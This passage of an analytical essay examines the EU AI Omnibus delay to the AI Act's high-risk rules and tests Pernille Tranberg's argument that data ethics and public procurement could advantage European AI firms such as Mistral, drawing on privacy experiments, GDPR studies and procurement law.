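| Machine-readable marking by AI generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The AI Omnibus also removes AI in machinery from most of the AI Act and leaves the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery. Companies must still take steps to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The Omnibus adds a ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers apps designed for that purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

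### For and against the delay

The practical argument for delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. The law requires high-risk AI to be accurate and robust, for example, and standards explain in detail how to meet such requirements. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. A provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and in some countries no authority was ready to advise them. The European Parliament and Council of the EU argue that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs significantly.

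Danish politicians and businesses supported a delay. In October 2025 the Danish government proposed a one-year pause for the high-risk rules, according to MLex's *Danish proposals to simplify EU digital rules include AI law requirements delay* (2025). In the analysis *EU's digitale omnibus om kunstig intelligens*, the Danish industry confederation's DI Digital welcomes the final deal, with reservations. Denmark has no equivalent of Mistral, so Tranberg's explanation of why governments soften their positions needs to include companies that merely use AI, which exist in every country and also want lighter rules.

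Critics object that the delay leaves people without protection. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argues that the EU should have provided guidance, money and strong enforcement instead of postponing safeguards that did not yet apply. Those measures would have been a better response to authorities that were running late, but they could not have produced finished standards by August 2026.

Another objection is that some systems already on the market could remain outside the rules permanently, as Soares (2026) warned before the deal in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. This remains possible under the final text. If a company lawfully sells even one copy of a recruitment system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same system without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The original law already exempted older systems,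 but the delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify. Some software may lose the exemption through frequent updates, and the GDPR and the AI Act's bans still apply to exempt systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, a deadline that would probably apply to the Copenhagen emergency software if it is still in use.

Tranberg does not seem to have published a signed comment on the AI Omnibus. In 2023 she accepted a wait of at least two years before the rules applied as part of a slow democratic process. She expected responsible companies to follow the rules early, and others, above all the American giants, to "drag things out". For the listed high-risk uses, the wait will now be four years from the political agreement. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have paid for compliance well before their competitors have to.

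## Regulation as a competitive advantage for European companies

Tranberg describes two ways responsible use of data could help European companies. In the 2016 book, customers choose companies they trust with their data. In her 2023 article, public bodies buy only legally and ethically responsible technology, which creates a market for European suppliers.

### Customers who reward trust

Hasselbalch and Tranberg compare data ethics to environmental protection, which began as the concern of a few and became a legal requirement, an investor demand and a market. They expected data ethics to follow the same course, but faster. Until then, they wrote, privacy would be "for the elite", who can afford to pay for it.

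The book includes more than 50 examples of ethical practice, taken from interviews, media reports and companies' own websites. It doesn't endorse or compare the companies, and it describes most as still at an experimental stage. The examples show that people were trying to build businesses that handled data ethically, but not that these businesses did better than similar ones that handled data less carefully.

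ProtonMail, an encrypted email service, is the example with the best figures. According to DataEthics.eu's *Privacy Embedded in Innovation* (2016), a chapter of the book, ProtonMail sought $100,000 on a crowdfunding site in 2014. It raised twice that by the third day and over half a million dollars within a month. Spending money is stronger evidence of demand for privacy than answering a survey. But the campaign came a year after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and four years before the GDPR applied. ProtonMail is also Swiss, so EU law can hardly explain its early success.

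Vai Kai, a German maker of internet-connected wooden dolls, fits Tranberg's argument better. The company deliberately left out cameras and microphones and made the dolls private by default. Its chief executive, Matas Petrikas, saw European customers' growing awareness of privacy as a competitive advantage. The chapter gives no sales figures, so the evidence is Petrikas's opinion, and he has a commercial interest in the claim.

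Several of the book's other examples are American. The search engine DuckDuckGo gained 50% more users in 2013, the year of Snowden's revelations. Ello, a social network that rejected advertising, had 3,000 to 4,000 sign-ups an hour in 2014 but closed in 2023. Privacy can therefore attract customers, but it is not only a European selling point, and early interest may not last.

Tranberg's *DATAETIK*, the slides for a 2017 talk, gives two larger companies as examples. LEGO avoided third-party cookies and Google Analytics, stored data in Europe and encouraged children to use pseudonyms. The Dutch navigation company TomTom deleted data after 24 hours, and Tranberg recommended it over its American rival Fitbit. TomTom gave up sports watches at around that time, so good privacy did not save that part of its business. According to *Dieter Carstensen* (2017), Andreea Belu's report for DataEthics.eu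 on a talk by LEGO's head of digital child safety, LEGO had originally modelled its approach on an American law on children's privacy, as the best solution available.

### Stated concern and actual purchases

Tranberg's slides also include survey findings that seven in ten people worry about their data, eight in ten believe that everyone sells it to third parties, 40% to 60% reject personalisation, and one in three give false information about themselves. The slides list several sources together, so the audience could not tell which figure came from which survey.

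These figures measure what people say, which depends heavily on the question. In a 2015 EU survey that the book cites, about four in ten people accepted companies using their online behaviour to tailor adverts and content. When a Danish survey asked more specifically about adverts that follow people from one website to another, only 10% called this a good use of cookies. In the EU survey, 71% also accepted data collection as a condition of using many digital services. Tranberg concedes in her slides that "convenience is king", although people have a limit beyond which a service feels creepy.

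The book also describes experiments in which people had to give something up for privacy. In one from 2007, participants bought batteries or sex toys through a special search engine. When it listed only the shops, they chose the cheapest products, but when it also gave clear information about each shop's privacy protection, they paid about 5% more on average to buy from the most protective shops.

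In another experiment, researchers gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that tracked their purchases, then let them switch. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to switch. The book attributes the difference to advance information about privacy, but the researchers actually varied which card people received first. The result is a better argument for making privacy the default, as the GDPR requires, than for relying on customers to pay extra for it.

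A commercial test was more discouraging. At a DataEthics.eu conference in 2018, a speaker from the Dutch company Playwall described a system that let people read online articles in return for answering five questions. Of the 40,000 people the company had approached, only 0.3%, or about 120, wanted to pay with money, according to Privacy Laws & Business (2018). Playwall treated the answers as anonymous, so people may have felt they were giving up little. At the same event, the encrypted storage company Tresorit reported growth of 4,000% since the start of 2015, but a small company can grow that fast if it starts from very little.

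Companies find the effect of trust hard to measure. *Big data ethics as new business asset?* (Heuer, 2018), by Tranberg's co-author on *Fake It*, quotes a spokeswoman for the Berlin fertility app Clue. She said that users often gave privacy as their reason for choosing the app, but that it was difficult to attribute growth to privacy.

The argument is stronger when the customer is another company. Wire, a Swiss messaging service, told Heuer that it stressed security and compliance to corporate customers and did not mention ethics. A company that uses a messaging service has its own duties under the GDPR, so it has a legal reason to choose a careful supplier even if its managers care little about privacy. The law creates demand in this case, but an American supplier that complies can meet it too.

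### Public bodies as buyers

In her 2023 article on DataEthics.eu, Tranberg says that politicians could turn compliance into a real advantage by requiring all public bodies in the EU to choose legally and ethically responsible technology. Public bodies that needed a cloud service or a chatbot "could start by looking around Europe". She expects this to give "a huge and necessary boost" to companies such as Mistral and SupWiz, a Danish chatbot company that she presents as a role model for GDPR compliance. Even when the law binds all competitors, a large buyer that demands more than the law requires can reward the companies that meet its demands.

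*White Paper on Data Ethics in Public Procurement* (Hasselbalch, Olsen and Tranberg, 2020) had already set out how this might work. A public body would assess the risks of a planned AI system, screen the market, choose a supplier, write ethical conditions into the contract and check that the supplier keeps to them. It would exclude companies that courts or European institutions had found guilty of certain abuses, such as profiling citizens in violation of their fundamental rights. The white paper also calls for a handbook, an online help desk and an EU directive on public purchases of AI.

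The idea already had some official support in Denmark, where the Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics' *Data for the Benefit of the People* (2018) included data ethics in public procurement among its nine recommendations. According to DataEthics.eu's *Responses white paper on public procurement*, Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, welcomed the white paper in May 2020 and said the Commission shared its objectives. The EU has since published voluntary model clauses for AI contracts, far less than the binding directive the white paper called for.

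The white paper's requirements exclude "black box" systems, whose results experts can't explain. This standard would be hard to apply today because, read literally, it would exclude any chatbot built on a large language model, including Mistral's. In 2023 Tranberg described OpenAI's and Google's models as black boxes because outsiders can't see their training data, and contrasted them with the "open source" models of Meta and Mistral. Mistral lets people download many of its models, but it doesn't publish their training data either.

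### How a municipality would buy a chatbot

Suppose a Danish municipality wants a chatbot to answer questions about waste collection and childcare. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, the municipality must open the contract to bidders across the EU if it is worth at least €216,000, the 2026 threshold for local authorities. It may talk to suppliers beforehand, starting with European ones, as long as this gives them no unfair advantage.

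The municipality's requirements must be proportionate and relate to what it is buying. It must also treat bidders equally.

| Possible requirement | May the municipality set it? | Could a US supplier meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot tells users that it is a machine | Yes, and the AI Act already requires it | Yes |
| Users can ask for a human | Yes | Yes |
| Data stays in the EU or wider European Economic Area | Yes, if the type of data justifies it | Yes, with European data centres |
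| The supplier has a general data-ethics policy | Normally no | Yes |
| Europeans own the supplier | Normally no | No |

Any company established in the EU can bid, including the Irish subsidiary of an American group or a Danish reseller of its software. A company bidding directly from the United States has a right to equal treatment only if a trade agreement covers the contract, and these agreements do not cover every local purchase. Large American suppliers can avoid this problem by bidding through their European subsidiaries.

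Hasselbalch and colleagues would give priority to bidders with technical facilities in the EU or wider European Economic Area only "in certain circumstances", such as when sensitive data is combined with critical infrastructure. This priority would probably not apply to a chatbot about waste collection. Their criterion is the location of the facilities, not the owner's nationality. Ownership can still matter, because US law can oblige American companies to hand over data they store in Europe. A municipality has more reason to guard against this risk when a system handles health records than when it answers questions about waste collection.

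Ethical quality can also affect the scoring. Suppose the municipality awards up to 60 points for quality, including data protection, and up to 40 for price. A Danish supplier scores 54 for quality and 32 for price, while an American rival scores 47 and 40, so the American company wins by 87 points to 86. If quality counted for 70 points and price for 30, the Danish company would win with the same bid, by about 87 points to 85. Public buyers can therefore help an ethical supplier without excluding anyone, but they may have to pay more.

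The law also limits how far public buyers can judge a company as a whole. They can set standards for a product and how the supplier makes it, but according to the directive's preamble, they should not require a general policy on social or environmental responsibility. The white paper's requirement that bidders have a data-ethics policy is therefore safest if it covers only the system on offer, such as a chatbot for a municipality.

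Tranberg's comparison with green procurement shows another obstacle, since green procurement is mostly voluntary in the EU, as the white paper notes. *Denmark*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, adds that Denmark has no tradition of mandatory green requirements beyond the EU minimum. Sanchez-Graells (2024) argues in *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* that regulating the public sector's use of trustworthy AI requires an alternative approach.

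A general preference for European suppliers would require a change in the law. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in July 2024 to revise the procurement rules to allow one in certain strategic sectors. Such a preference could help Mistral and SupWiz more directly than the AI Act, but it would reward them for being European, whether or not they used data ethically.

### The burden on small companies

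Tranberg's 2023 article includes an objection from Nikolaj Wædegaard, an industry director at the Danish Chamber of Commerce. He supports risk-based rules but expects the AI Act's documentation requirements to hit small and medium-sized companies "particularly hard" and create unfair competition. This could happen because some compliance costs barely depend on a company's size. If documentation cost €100,000, it would take 10% of a company's annual turnover if that turnover were €1 million, but 0.001% if it were €10 billion.

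Tranberg does not dispute these costs but argues that public demand could compensate for them. This would help small companies that win public contracts, but not those that sell only to private customers or merely use AI. The AI Act also offers small companies some relief, including simpler documentation and lighter fines.

The white paper could add to the problem. It calls for bidders to show access to ten kinds of expertise, from data science and law to staff training. It also calls for external audits and references from earlier AI contracts. A large American supplier could provide these more easily than a start-up bidding for its first public contract. To help companies like SupWiz, Tranberg's proposal would therefore need lighter requirements for low-risk purchases.

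### Evidence from the GDPR

The fear that privacy law would damage European business is older than the GDPR. In 2012 the CBI, Britain's main business lobby, warned that the Commission's proposal would put European companies at a "competitive disadvantage" by raising costs and restricting innovation. Researchers have since tried to measure these effects.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It concludes that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Using a model of the app market, it estimates that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, reports that the number of new apps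 that became successful also fell, by more than 40%, and that apps became less intrusive.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a response from the University of Oxford, argues that the study probably overestimates the number of apps that left because of the GDPR. The study has no control group of comparable apps that the law did not affect. The response also points out that less than 18% of Google Play's revenue came from Europe. Downloads rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, but this is weak evidence against the study, because people can download more while having fewer apps to choose from. The missing control group is a more serious problem, since Google also removes apps for reasons of its own.

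In a 2023 study of market concentration, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR began to apply, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU users. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that the websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, and that Google and Facebook were among the main beneficiaries. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect on advertising suppliers persisted.

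The GDPR seems to have changed the market for tracking in mobile apps very little. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compares nearly two million Android apps from the UK store from before and after the law took effect. It finds that tracking by outside companies changed to a limited extent and that a few large companies still dominated the market. This can be consistent with the finding that apps became less intrusive, because an app can ask for less access to a phone and still contain trackers.

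None of these studies compares how European and foreign companies fared, so none tests Tranberg's claim directly. But they make it harder to believe that strict rules automatically help smaller European companies. The GDPR also applies to foreign platforms, but they can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers. Stronger enforcement might change this result, because the studies cover years in which authorities had fined few of the largest platforms.

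Looser rules might not favour European companies. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that the Digital Omnibus could create legal uncertainty and loopholes that large foreign companies have the lawyers and money to exploit. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, has also warned the Commission against giving these large companies new advantages. The Centre suggests that barriers within the EU's single market, obstacles to investment and concentrated market power probably hold back innovation more than regulation does. Its argument is a reasoned prediction rather than a measured effect, but it weakens the assumption that European companies would gain most from deregulation.

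### What happened to Mistral

In December 2023, Mistral had just raised €400 million from investors including the American firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tranberg feared that the investors might make the company move its legal headquarters to the United States, but she also thought European public bodies could give it enough business to grow at home.

In early 2026 Mistral was still based in Paris. Its largest shareholder was ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which had invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for a stake of about 11%. The deal valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, almost six times its value when Tranberg wrote. American investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, took part in the same funding round, but foreign capital did not force the company to leave.

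Mistral's growth only partly matches Tranberg's more hopeful prediction. Its customers included large private companies such as the bank BNP Paribas and the shipping group CMA CGM, but public demand also contributed. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the company. The AI Act does not cover military systems, so this agreement is not evidence that complying with the law wins customers. France had reason to choose a French supplier for the sake of national independence.

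Mistral has not treated the AI Act as a clear advantage either. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause on the law's main duties. Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that same month, but so did its American competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
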